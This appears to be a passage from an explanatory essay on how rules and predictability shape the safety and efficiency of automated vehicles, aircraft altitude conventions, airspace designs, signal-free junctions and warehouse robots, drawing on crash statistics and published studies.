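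To look for such an effect, Jang checked how many of the cars were stationary when the crash happened. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the automated cars and 65% of the human-driven ones were stationary, and Jang sees no sign of the bias in this. But the figures hardly rule it out, because cars hit while braking hard are usually still moving, and a larger share of the automated cars were moving.

Crash records do not show why the driver behind failed to stop. The driver may have been looking at a phone, or may have expected the robotaxi to go through an amber light. A robotaxi that leaves a long gap ahead can also brake more gently, which protects it from the car behind even if other drivers do not find it predictable. The roads also differed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

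The same caution applies to the overall safety figures. In work submitted to a journal, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's total crash rate was 68% below the human rate, but the difference was 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, partly because nearly half of its cars in the sample had nobody inside. A peer-reviewed 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles and, according to ScienceBlog, found 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. Teoh and colleagues found no reduction for cyclists, but they had data on only three such crashes.

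*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), also peer-reviewed, matched crashes by their circumstances. Automated vehicles did better than human-driven ones in most situations, but they were about five times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and twice as likely in turns. The sample mixed driverless cars with ordinary cars that have driver assistance, so these findings don't contradict the results for Waymo.

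These numbers are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the roads they use, but weak evidence that the cars are predictable. A computer doesn't drive drunk and can brake within a fraction of a second, so it could have an excellent safety record while regularly startling people, some of whom then avoid the crash themselves.

### Measuring surprise directly

To measure whether a car surprises people, researchers need a model of what people expect. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) describes a measure of surprise built at Waymo. A neural network trained on real traffic assigns probabilities to where each vehicle could be over the next few seconds. The software then calculates how poorly the vehicle's actual movement fits that prediction.

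The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability. If the network gives a car a 60% chance of going straight on and a 40% chance of turning right, going straight has a surprisal of 0.51, even though it was the likeliest outcome and ought to surprise nobody. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore propose *residual information*:

log(probability of the likeliest outcome / probability of what happened)

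Going straight now scores 0 and turning right scores 0.41. This scoring also works for exact positions on the road, where surprisal depends on how finely the programmer divides the road into squares. When the prediction is a bell curve, the score grows with distance from the centre just as the penalty does in Chiva Gil and colleagues' planner.

Another measure, *antithesis*, compares an old prediction with a new one about the same moment. It counts only outcomes that seemed unlikely before and now seem likelier. Suppose a car on a highway has its indicator on, and the network assigns equal probability to the car changing lane and staying put. When the car changes lane and removes all doubt, a standard measure of changed beliefs rises from 0 to 0.69. Antithesis stays at 0, because drivers were prepared for either outcome. If the network had given the lane change only a 5% chance, antithesis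 would reach 3.0. Antithesis can also detect hard braking early, because braking changes where the car will be in a second before it much affects where the car is now.

The researchers tried the measures on two events that Waymo cars had recorded. In one, a car suddenly cut in front of another. In the other, a car stopped abruptly halfway through a right turn. They expected the scores to peak at these moments and compared how clearly each measure showed the peak. Both manoeuvres were by other vehicles, and the paper does not score Waymo's own driving, although it suggests that developers could use the measures for that. They would need to be careful, because the network uses data from the Waymo's sensors, while a truck may block the view of the driver behind. The scores could therefore differ greatly from what that driver finds surprising.

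Some surprises are also justified, as when a car brakes for a child who runs out. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes to allow for this by reporting four things separately instead of a single score:

- how likely the car's movement is under a declared model of normal driving;
- whether its intention becomes clear early enough for people nearby to respond;
- whether its indicators, brake lights, movement and choice of gap all point to the same intention;
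- how abruptly it moves when nothing visible or verifiable explains it.

If a pedestrian has 3 seconds to decide whether to cross and needs 1 second to respond, the car must make its intention clear within 2 seconds.

Few studies directly compare automated and human driving on any such scale. *Are you a robot?* (2024) reports that automated driving was harder to predict than human driving, and warns that this can accompany abrupt braking and sudden changes of speed. It leaves testing on data from real vehicles to future work. We therefore don't yet know whether today's robotaxis surprise people more or less than human drivers do, and Waymo is probably in the best position to find out.

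### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Drivers should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that the company's cars follow this rule but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests piled up and cars waited in the road for replies.

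Stopping to ask is about as cautious as an individual action can be, and the practice had worked in smaller outages. It failed because all the cars relied on the same group of people. As an invented example, suppose 20 workers each take 10 seconds per request, so they can answer 120 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 200 a minute, the queue grows by 80 every minute, and a car that joins it after ten minutes will wait almost seven minutes for an answer. Any shared queue grows like this when requests arrive faster than they can be answered. Each waiting car also adds to the congestion by blocking others.

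Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure probably counts the same stoppages, which can include several by one car. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

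Accounts of the effect on emergency services differ mainly in tone. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". SFCTA lists at least three. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, told the regulator that its records are incomplete, so three is best read as a minimum.

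Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop if they are unsure. Human drivers can steer around one stopped car, but hundreds of them change the traffic for everyone, including one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that a system that treats each car as independent may have trouble untangling them. Someone may have to move a particular car before the others can go.

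The written rule was clear throughout, so the problem was how people and machines carried it out. At a four-way stop, other drivers expect a car to go when its turn comes. If it stays put, they can't tell whether it is about to move. On the busiest streets, police officers had to direct traffic by hand, which replaced the rule. Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should shorten the queue for remote help and make the cars behave more as people expect.

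### School buses and sharper elbows

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The rule applies even if no child is in sight, because a child may step out from behind the bus believing that all the traffic has stopped. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. Waymo replied that the car had been pulling out of a driveway and that the lights and stop arm were not visible from that angle. But Austin's school district then reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, some after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. In December, Waymo filed a voluntary recall over how its cars slow and stop for school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

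Nobody was hurt in the Austin school bus cases. A car that slows for a stopped bus, detects no children and drives on is applying much the same logic as Tesla's software did at stop signs. An absolute rule is easier to justify for school buses, because the people who depend on it are small, hard to see and bad at judging traffic. Local driving habits don't justify passing either, since drivers generally do stop, and a car that doesn't is both breaking the law and doing something others don't expect.

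The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo's cars had become less timid and begun to drive more like San Francisco's human drivers. A Waymo manager told the paper that the change was deliberate and that the company needed it to expand on busy streets. Assertiveness can make a car more predictable, because a car that takes its turn promptly is easier to read than one that hesitates. But the change itself may surprise people, because a software update can alter a whole fleet in days, whereas human drivers change their habits individually over years. A cyclist who has learned that Waymo's cars always hang back may still expect them to after they have stopped doing so.

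### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

People can also take advantage of a timid car. Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) analyses this as a game of chicken at a crossing. The pedestrian and the driver each want to go first, but a collision is worse for both than giving way, and much worse for the pedestrian.

As an illustration, suppose a pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing immediately instead of waiting, and loses 100,000 if a car hits them. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 100,000. With human drivers, some of whom are distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop, that chance might be 1 in 1,000, so pedestrians wait. If they know that an automated car always sees them and yields, they can step out whenever they like. The car can't deter them, because it will brake once someone is in the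 road.

Pedestrians who step out in front of a robotaxi delay its passengers. A robotaxi travelling at 10 metres per second covers 50 metres in 5 seconds. If somebody steps out every 50 metres and each interruption adds 8 seconds, its average speed drops below 4 metres per second. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could act with impunity, which might lead to neighbourhoods better suited to walking but might also make automated cars too slow to compete in city centres. Human drivers avoid this problem because they are slightly unpredictable. Similarly, Tennenholtz's cautious investors each kept to the law only because it left the other's choice uncertain.

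Field evidence gives this only limited support so far. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford hid a driver inside a costume that looked like an empty car seat, then drove past people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. The 67 participants mostly dealt with the seemingly driverless car as they would with any other. Trouble arose when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. But most of them were encountering such a car for the first time, and the game requires people to know that the car will yield, which they could learn only by experience.

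San Francisco has had driverless cars for long enough for people to learn how they behave. News reports describe men there who stood in front of a Waymo to stop it leaving while they harassed the woman inside. These cases show that people can exploit the cars' caution, but not how often they do. Waymo's low rate of crashes with pedestrians doesn't show this either, because in Millard-Ball's game people step out when they won't be hit. A better test would be to compare how often pedestrians cross in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars on the same street, and to repeat the comparison as the robotaxis become more familiar.

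The model also leaves out much of what deters pedestrians from stepping in front of cars. They can't always tell which cars are automated, a human driver may be coming the other way, and most people don't like to hold up strangers. If exploitation does become common, a manufacturer could make its cars a little less willing to yield before a pedestrian has committed to crossing, but it couldn't threaten to hit one who has.

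### Copying the cars nearby

A designer could have a car learn local habits from the traffic around it instead of programming them one by one. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, proposed that if all the nearby drivers are doing the same thing, the car probably should too. Their car learns from nearby drivers as it drives, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents needed examples of a group's behaviour before they joined it.

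The car measures several features of the others' movement, such as their change of position and heading from one moment to the next. It does this for three groups: cars that have passed through the spot where it is now, cars currently in its lane, and all cars nearby. For each feature and group, it works out the average *μ* and the variance *σ*², which is small when the drivers agree. Its planner then subtracts

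*β* × (difference between the car's own movement and *μ*) / *σ*²

from the usual reward for driving well, added up over all the features and groups. The number *β* sets how much the car cares about fitting in.

Dividing by the variance makes the car copy mainly the features of driving on which other cars agree. Suppose three nearby cars are doing 29, 30 and 31 metres per second, and the car is doing 25. The variance is 1 and the penalty is 5*β*. If the others are doing 24, 30 and 36, the average is the same but the variance is 36, and the penalty falls to about 0.14*β*. The paper also rescales the features so that speeds and angles are comparable. When other cars agreed on speed but not on direction, the simulated car copied only their speed.

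Landolfi and Dragan compared it with an ordinary planner in four simulated scenes:

- **Stalled car.** The car's sensors missed a stalled vehicle ahead. The ordinary car crashed into it, and the copying car swerved where the others had.
- **Ambulance.** The car had no rule about ambulances, but moved to the right-hand lane when everyone else did.
- **Speeding.** The others were slightly over the limit, and the car sped up without quite matching them.
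- **Highway exit.** Three cars ahead took an exit, and the car followed them off the highway, although its destination lay straight on.

The researchers showed people videos of these scenes and asked which car they preferred. Most chose the copying car, but the other one had crashed, so the researchers ran a second study without the stalled car. In that study, 83% preferred to ride in the copying car and 91% preferred to share the road with it, even though it took the wrong exit. Participants called it "predictable" and "considerate". One wanted to share the road with the copying car but ride in the other. The paper's statistics imply that each study had only 12 participants, so these percentages amount to 10 and 11 people, and they were judging animations rather than real rides.

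The mistake in the exit example is harmless, but the same kind of mistake could be serious. The car can't tell whether other drivers agree because they know something or because they happen to want the same thing. It will also copy shared bad habits, so if everyone drives too fast for an icy road, it will too, although perhaps a little slower than the others. Copying is least reliable in confusing conditions. When Landolfi and Dragan added enough noise to the other cars' paths, the car no longer recognised the swerve and hit the stalled vehicle.

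The method becomes less reliable if many cars use it. Suppose each human driver has an independent 10% chance of misreading a closed lane. Three in a row will all get it wrong only once in a thousand times, so their agreement is good evidence. But if the second and third cars are copying the first, all three will be wrong 10% of the time, and they will agree just as closely. Copying also lowers the variance among the cars, which makes the next car more likely to copy them. Landolfi and Dragan see their method as a temporary aid while most drivers are human, but suggest that it might also be good for automated cars to copy one another when they can't communicate. A designer would at least want to give automated cars less weight than human drivers. At a dark junction in San Francisco, a robotaxi that copied the human drivers might have kept moving, but one that copied the robotaxis in front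 of it would have stopped behind them.

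## What restrictions cost and when they raise risk

The robotaxis that stopped at dark junctions in San Francisco held up the city because a cautious procedure broke down. Rules also have costs when they work as intended:

- **Longer trips and waits.** Shoham and Tennenholtz's snake law can send a robot round the whole grid to reach the point just behind it.
- **Unused space.** On a road with two lanes each way, cars heading into a city in the morning may queue in two lanes while the other two are nearly empty.
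- **Crowding.** A rule that keeps agents out of some places gathers them in the places that remain. If something then goes wrong, they are more likely to be in one another's way.

Restrictions that lengthen trips or leave space unused waste time and money. Crowding can also make a rule more dangerous than no rule, and the clearest example is the rule for choosing aircraft cruising altitudes.

### Ten levels in the sky

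Pilots who fly by sight in the United States choose an altitude according to their course. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, those on a magnetic course from 0 to 179 degrees fly at an odd thousand feet plus 500, such as 5,500, and those on a course from 180 to 359 degrees fly at an even thousand plus 500, such as 6,500. Airliners follow a similar rule. Two aircraft on exactly opposite courses are therefore always at different altitudes. But courses of 10 and 170 degrees both count as eastbound, so two aircraft on them may be at the same altitude even though they meet almost head-on.

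In an idealised block of sky with ten levels 1,000 feet apart, five for each direction, aircraft 50 feet tall fly on random courses. When two of them reach the point where their paths cross at the same moment and nobody intervenes, they collide if their heights differ by less than 50 feet. If each picks a height at random from the whole 10,000 feet, this happens about 1% of the time. If both hold their assigned levels exactly, they have a one in two chance of using the same set of levels and then a one in five chance of being on the same level, so they collide 10% of the time.

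Sloppy flying reduces the danger. This is how the result changes if each aircraft's error is equally likely to be anywhere within a given range:

| How closely aircraft hold their levels | Crossing pairs that overlap in height |
|---|---|
| Exactly | 10% |
| Within 50 feet | 7.5% |
| Within 100 feet | 4.4% |
| Within 200 feet | 2.3% |
| Within 500 feet | 1% |

With errors of up to 500 feet either way, the aircraft fill the whole block evenly again, as if they had chosen their heights at random. Better altimeters and autopilots reduce these errors, which moves traffic up the table. This is one form of the navigation paradox, in which more precise navigation raises the risk of collision.

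Patlovany (1997), in *U.S. Aviation Regulations Increase Probability of Midair Collisions*, found the same pattern by simulation. He simulated aircraft flying between randomly placed airports under four systems: the American rules, random altitudes and two alternatives of his own. He counted how many pairs were on collision courses as altitude errors grew. The American rules produced about four times as many such pairs as random altitudes did, and the risk rose in direct proportion to how well pilots complied. The factor of ten in the idealised case depends on the spacing between levels, the height of the aircraft and the size of their errors, so his factor need not match it.

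### What the calculation leaves out

The idealised case ignores closing speed. Two aircraft flying at the same speed on random courses approach each other, on average, at 1.27 times that speed. Two that share a level under the rule are both eastbound or both westbound, so their average is only 0.93 times. Aircraft that close more slowly meet less often, so the rule multiplies collisions per hour by about seven instead of ten. Patlovany found that closing speeds were only slightly lower under the American rules, but almost half as high under his two alternatives.

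It also ignores controllers and collision avoidance systems, which matter more. Suppose controllers must keep crossing aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart in height or separate them some other way. At random altitudes, 19% of crossing pairs would be closer than that. With assigned levels, only the 10% that share a level need attention, and a controller can find them by comparing two numbers. So the rule nearly halves the number of conflicts but makes any that a controller misses more dangerous.

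In the idealised case, random altitudes would be worse overall only if they made controllers and avoidance systems miss ten times as large a share of impending collisions. This seems possible for airliners, because random altitudes would make a controller's job much harder. It is less plausible for light aircraft whose pilots rely mainly on looking out of the window, since assigned altitudes do little to help them see each other.

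### Letting altitude follow course

In *The Continuous Altitude Rule*, a letter to an aviation magazine, Paielli (2002), an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed a rule that keeps the order and removes most of the crowding. Cruising altitude would rise by 1,000 feet for every 180 degrees of course. If northbound aircraft fly at 30,000 feet, eastbound ones fly at 30,500, southbound ones at 31,000 and westbound ones at 31,500. The pattern starts again at 32,000.

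In the idealised case, random pairs of aircraft would still overlap in height about 1% of the time, but only when their courses were within 9 degrees of each other. Such aircraft approach each other at no more than 16% of their own speed, so pilots and controllers would have much longer to notice.

Paielli's example was the collision near Überlingen, where the courses crossed at about 90 degrees. His rule would have put the two aircraft 500 feet apart vertically. He argued that a collision would then have been extremely unlikely even if nobody had acted, and that contradictory instructions would also have been extremely unlikely. But 500 feet is only half the usual spacing between levels, so unless controllers accepted smaller gaps, they would have to deal with about as many conflicts as if aircraft flew at random altitudes.

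Patlovany's own version fits a full circle into 1,000 feet. A pilot picks the altitude at which the altimeter's hundreds hand points in the same direction as the course would on a compass with north at the top. For a course of 110 degrees, that means about 300 feet above a whole thousand. Flying's *Cruisin for Bruisin* collects letters from pilots, several of whom agreed that the existing rule had problems but disliked this solution:

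- Many older aircraft lack a compass display that makes the comparison easy, so their pilots would have to do mental arithmetic.
- A pilot who followed the rule while circling near an airport would have to climb or descend 1,000 feet, just when looking out for traffic matters most.
- It was unclear how the rule would work where controllers assign altitudes, or where aircraft move on to oceanic rules.
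- Faulty altimeters and imprecise flying already scatter aircraft enough.

The editors replied that pilots could use a transparent sticker on the altimeter instead of doing the arithmetic, and that altitudes assigned by controllers would take priority. The point about scatter is partly valid for light aircraft, but the table suggests that even with errors of up to 200 feet, the risk is still more than twice that of random altitudes. One letter-writer said his instructor had taught him to avoid round altitudes, and that he had since had three near misses in which only that difference in height kept the aircraft apart.

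Another writer proposed a compromise that would add 250 feet for each quarter of the compass, and also thought it might be more acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration, which had turned Patlovany down. With four times as many levels in the idealised block, a crossing pair would share a level 2.5% of the time. According to Air Facts Journal, 89% of more than 600 pilots at a 2018 webinar on midair collisions voted against the current rules. However, the figure appears in Patlovany's biography, and people who attend such a webinar are not a random sample of pilots.

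### A random distance to the right

Over the oceans, aircraft often follow the same track at levels 1,000 feet apart. According to OpsGroup, a network for flight crews and operators, modern navigation can keep each aircraft within 0.05 nautical miles (about 90 metres) of the centreline. An aircraft that climbs to the wrong level by mistake may therefore arrive exactly where another one is. *NAT Doc 007* (2026), the International Civil Aviation Organization's North Atlantic manual, estimates that height errors contribute more to collision risk in the region's main airspace than large sideways errors do.

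The remedy is the strategic lateral offset. A crew chooses at random to fly on the centreline or up to 2 nautical miles to the right of it, in steps of a tenth of a mile if the aircraft's computer allows. The crew doesn't need permission from controllers. Crews may not offset to the left, and an aircraft that cannot fly an offset automatically must stay on the centreline.

Suppose a height error puts two aircraft on the same track at the same level. The chance that they are also in the same sideways position depends on how crews choose:

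| Choice of position | Flying the same way | Flying opposite ways |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the centreline | 100% | 100% |
| 40% on the centreline, 40% at 1 mile, 20% at 2 miles | 36% | 16% |
| Equal shares at 0, 1 and 2 miles | 33% | 11% |
| Equal shares at every tenth of a mile | 5% | 0.2% |

The second row uses the shares that OpsGroup gives for North Atlantic crews, in a post that predates the regular use of tenths. With three positions to choose from, a third of aircraft should ideally fly on the centreline, so crews were not far from the ideal when more than 40% did not offset, as OpsGroup complains. The introduction of tenths has since considerably raised the share that should offset.

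The procedure works because crews all offset to the same side but vary the distance. They have to agree on the side, as drivers do on a road, or two aircraft flying in opposite directions could offset onto the same line. A convention for the distance is unnecessary, and making the distance predictable would bring back the crowding.

ICAO's *OESB* (2025), a bulletin on oceanic errors, describes a case from November 2024 in which a crew wrongly believed that they had clearance to fly at 34,000 feet. When they levelled off, another aircraft was alongside at the same height, flying in the same direction and offset 2 miles right of the centreline. Only one aircraft in a pair has to offset to keep the two apart, so a crew can benefit without waiting for everyone else to adopt the procedure.

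Offsets do little where tracks cross, because they only move the crossing point by a mile or two. They also don't always keep an aircraft out of another's turbulent wake, since wind can carry a wake sideways. ICAO lets crews contact one another by radio to find a better combination of offsets.

### Free flight, layers, zones and tubes

Traffic that is much denser than today's would make the choice of rules more important. Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Airspace Structure and Capacity for Decentralized Separation Using Fast-Time Simulations*, compared four designs as part of a European project called Metropolis. They simulated small personal aircraft over an area 40 nautical miles square, with between 2,625 and 4,875 in the air at once. The average trip was 30 miles at 120 knots. The designs ranged from complete freedom to a timetable:

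- **Full Mix.** Aircraft fly straight to their destinations at the most economical altitude.
- **Layers.** Aircraft fly straight, but their heading determines their altitude. Each layer is 300 feet deep and covers 45 degrees of the compass. There are two sets of eight layers, with shorter flights in the lower set.
- **Zones.** Aircraft choose their altitude but follow one-way rings and spokes around a busy centre, like the roads of some old cities.
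- **Tubes.** Aircraft follow a fixed network of tubes, each just big enough for one of them. Before take-off, an aircraft reserves a time slot at every node on its route. If it can't find a free route within 30 minutes, the flight is cancelled.

In the first three designs, aircraft also ran software that looked 60 seconds ahead and steered them apart. A conflict meant two aircraft were about to come within 250 metres horizontally and 150 feet vertically of each other, and an intrusion meant they did.

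| | Full Mix | Layers | Zones | Tubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts and intrusions per flight | Low | Lowest | High | High |
| Energy per flight | Lowest | Slightly higher | Higher | Highest |
| Effect of avoidance manoeuvres in dense traffic | Added conflicts | Removed conflicts | Added many conflicts | Not used |
| Accommodated all the traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Sunil and colleagues ran the same traffic with the avoidance software on and off to measure its effect. A rise from 100 conflicts with it off to 150 with it on would score 0.5, and would mean that avoiding one aircraft had led to more conflicts with others. Full Mix levelled off at about 0.5 in dense traffic. Layers stayed below zero at every density they tried, so its avoidance manoeuvres tended to reduce the number of conflicts.

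#### Why layers helped

Headings within a layer differ by at most 45 degrees, so two aircraft flying at 120 knots in the same layer approach each other at no more than 92 knots. In Full Mix, they can meet head-on at 240 knots. Slower approaches bring fewer conflicts and leave more time to resolve them. *Structuring airspace into lateral zones for conflict prevention*, a later study, also credits the layers with spreading aircraft out.

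Layers also assign altitudes by direction, but their results differ from Patlovany's mostly because of the spacing and what the researchers counted. The simulated airspace was about 4,850 feet deep, so two aircraft at random heights would be within the 150-foot margin about 6% of the time. Two random aircraft in sixteen layers would share a layer about as often. At this spacing, layers reduce closing speeds without crowding aircraft in a way that makes intrusions more likely.

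Sunil and colleagues did not count collisions. If the aircraft were 10 feet tall and held their altitudes exactly, two aircraft whose paths crossed would be 15 times as likely to overlap in height when flying in layers as when flying at random altitudes. Lower closing speeds would offset much of this, but if all the avoidance software failed, there would still be about three times as many collisions per hour in layers as at random altitudes. Layers are a good choice as long as something else resolves most of the conflicts. *How Do Layered Airspace Design Parameters Affect Airspace Capacity and Safety?* (2016) derives a formula relating capacity to the design of the layers, which could help a designer choose their number and spacing.

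#### Why tubes and zones did badly

Tubes should have been the most predictable design because every aircraft had a conflict-free plan before takeoff, but such exact plans were useful only while their predictions were correct. Sunil and colleagues deliberately left wind out of the planning and then simulated winds of 12 to 22 knots. An aircraft flying at 120 knots into a 12-knot headwind would finish a 30-mile trip 100 seconds late, which in a tightly packed timetable puts it in another aircraft's slot.

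The tubes also forced aircraft that couldn't get a direct route to take long detours. This kept them in the air longer, so the tubes had the densest traffic even though they carried the fewest flights. In the densest scenario, which called for about 22,000 flights in an hour, the tubes handled fewer flights than the other designs did in the second-lightest scenario.

The researchers then added "rogue" aircraft that flew unpredictably through the airspace. Aircraft in tubes could now change speed to avoid them, but this made them miss their slots and come too close to other normal aircraft. In the other three designs, the total number of intrusions hardly changed. Wider time margins would have made the tubes more robust but reduced the number of flights even further.

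The Zones design crowded traffic horizontally because people wanted to travel in all directions, and the rings and spokes sent them through the same intersections. Sunil and colleagues acknowledge that such a structure might work better in airspace with a few dominant routes.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to tubes, because the other designs had avoidance software as a backup and tubes had none except against rogue aircraft. The simulation also gave every aircraft perfect knowledge of its neighbours. Its main result still seems sound, since the differences were large and appeared in several measures. Layers remove the choice of altitude, which matters least to most travellers, and leave them free to fly straight.

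### Junctions without signals

On the ground, a red light is probably the most familiar restriction on safe actions. If a signal alternates between 30 seconds of red and 30 of green, a driver who arrives at a random moment waits 7.5 seconds on average, even when nobody else is near the junction. If each of the two changes per minute takes 5 seconds, the junction is also idle for a sixth of the time in heavy traffic.

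Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, replace the signal with reservations:

1. An approaching car radios a computer at the junction with its size, its speed, and when and where it will arrive.
2. The computer divides the junction into small squares and simulates the car's path through them.
3. If every square is free at the moment the car needs it, the computer grants the reservation. If not, it refuses, and the car slows down and asks again.
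4. No car may enter without a reservation.

Cars on crossing roads can then pass through gaps in each other's traffic. The system still forbids some individually safe actions, because a car without a reservation must stop even if its path looks clear. But whereas a red light closes the whole approach, this system closes only the squares that another car will use, and only while that car needs them.

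In their first simulations, published in 2004, Dresner and Stone reported that reservations performed two to three hundred times better than traffic lights. Such a ratio can exaggerate the gain. If a signal delays each car by 20 seconds and reservations cut the delay to a tenth of a second, the ratio is 200, but each driver saves only about 20 seconds.

Serving cars in the order of their requests can also cause more delay than traffic signals. Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016) describe such cases in *Paradoxes of Reservation-Based Intersection Controls in Traffic Networks*. One reason is that a signal lets a group of cars follow one another closely, while serving cars in request order lets single cars from a side road keep interrupting a busy main road.

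The full gain requires every vehicle to be automated and connected. A human driver can't time their arrival at a reserved square to a fraction of a second, so the junction has to keep signals for human drivers and hold other traffic back while they cross. Pedestrians also need their own time to cross, and they would lose the information that a signal gives them because the reservations exist only in radio messages.

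### Roads without lanes

Lanes leave a lot of road empty. A typical car is about 1.8 metres wide and a motorway lane about 3.5, so even bumper-to-bumper traffic uses about half the width. Three such lanes take up 10.5 metres, which is enough for four cars side by side with half a metre between them and at each edge (9.7 metres).

*Lane-Free Artificial-Fluid Concept for Vehicular Traffic* (Papageorgiou et al., 2021) proposes giving up lanes once cars are automated and connected. Each car would take whatever position across the road suited its width and speed. Drivers today respond mainly to what is in front of them, but these cars would also "nudge" one another, so a fast car approaching from behind would cause those ahead to move aside slightly.

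Without lanes, the boundary between the two directions could also move. In the morning rush, inbound traffic might get 14 metres of a 21-metre-wide road and outbound traffic 7, which would use some of the capacity that a fixed division leaves idle. Some cities already move the boundary with reversible lanes, but only by whole lanes and at set times.

These gains depend on replacing the predictability that lanes provide. Without lanes to limit where other cars could be, each car needs accurate sensors or messages from its neighbours to predict where they will go. A human driver among them would have neither the lane markings nor the messages. The simulations by Papageorgiou and colleagues are preliminary and model a concept for fully automated traffic, so they are not evidence that today's mixed traffic could do without lanes.

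### One-way aisles in warehouses

Restrictions often increase capacity even in a warehouse, where the operator controls every robot and can change the rules overnight. For example, two parallel aisles might each be 20 metres long and wide enough for one robot, with robots moving at 1 metre per second. If robots alternately enter an aisle from opposite ends, each has to leave before the next can enter, so the aisle handles 180 robots an hour. If the aisle is one-way and robots follow 2 metres apart, it handles 1,800.

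A robot that has passed its shelf by 1 metre can't reverse, so it has to go round through the other aisle, a detour of 43 metres if the aisles are 2 metres apart. The detour has no benefit in a quiet warehouse, but in a busy one it causes far less delay than a blocked aisle. The simulated cars that kept to lanes only in dense traffic or with poor sensors faced a similar trade-off.

An operator can also discourage a direction of travel without forbidding it. In *Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assign a weight to each movement between neighbouring points on the warehouse floor. Going the wrong way along an aisle might count as five steps instead of one, so a robot will do it only for short distances. An optimisation program adjusts the weights to maximise the number of tasks the robots finish. The resulting maps improved throughput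 for three planning methods on eight test layouts, and the researchers produced maps for as many as 3,000 robots.

Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding*, go further by updating the costs in response to congestion while the robots work. An aisle could then favour one direction in the morning and the other in the afternoon. The robots can follow such changes because they all get the same map. A person who walks into the aisle doesn't have that map and would find a permanent one-way rule much easier to learn.

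## Exceptions to the rule and agents that break it

One-way aisles speed up a warehouse, but a robot that breaks down in one can block the robots behind it. Roads have the same problem when a lorry parks in a lane beside a solid centre line, which drivers may not cross. A driver behind the lorry can either obey the rule, and may have to wait all night, or cross into a lane that oncoming drivers expect to be clear.

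Going round the lorry takes a lot of empty road. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the lorry takes up 2.5, a car 1.8 metres wide that leaves a half-metre gap will be 1.3 metres over the line. At 5 m/s, the car needs 6 seconds to cover the 30 metres between pulling out and pulling back in. An oncoming car doing 20 m/s travels 120 metres in that time, so the road has to be empty for 150 metres if neither car is to brake. A driver who can see that far can go round safely. If a bend cuts the view to 60 metres, the two cars may be unable to stop in time, because together they need 67.5 metres to stop (with a 1-second reaction time and braking at 5 m/s², as before).

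Few people would object to a driver going round the lorry on a clearly empty road. Giving a machine the same permission is harder, because it could make the machine unpredictable to oncoming drivers.

### Falling back on a looser law

*Flexible Social Laws* (Briggs and Cook, 1995) addresses laws so strict that an agent can find no plan for reaching its goal. Agents first plan under the strict laws and fall back on looser ones if that fails. Briggs and Cook found that, except in the worst case, this can be exponentially more efficient than planning without laws, although the resulting plans may not be the best available.

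In *An Analysis of Social Laws in the Presence of Rogue Agents*, Southey describes a system in which each law has an importance rating. An agent whose laws forbid every available action discards the lowest-rated law, then the next, until it can move. A car blocked by a lorry, for example, might discard the rule against crossing the centre line before the rule against driving on the pavement.

Southey objects to this trigger because standing still is usually lawful, which leaves a stuck agent with a lawful option. It would be better for the agent to discard laws only after it has waited longer than it ever would if everyone obeyed them. If the longest red light on this road lasts 90 seconds, a car that has stood behind the lorry for two minutes can conclude that the lorry isn't queueing. The designer must also decide how long the law stays suspended. One turn may be too short to get round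 the obstacle, and a permanent suspension would abolish the law, so Southey suggests a period that grows each time the agent meets the same problem.

An oncoming driver may well see the lorry, and can then expect somebody to come round it. But the driver can't see how long the car has waited or whether its planner has run out of lawful plans. Ships have a similar problem when the stand-on vessel starts to manoeuvre under Rule 17.

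### Accepting a small chance of conflict

A law that prevents every possible conflict also forbids actions that would almost never cause one. *Non-Deterministic Social Laws* (Coen, 2000) proposed basing laws on how likely agents are to take different actions, and tolerating conflicts that are rare enough. Coen's traffic simulations showed that such laws can be more efficient.

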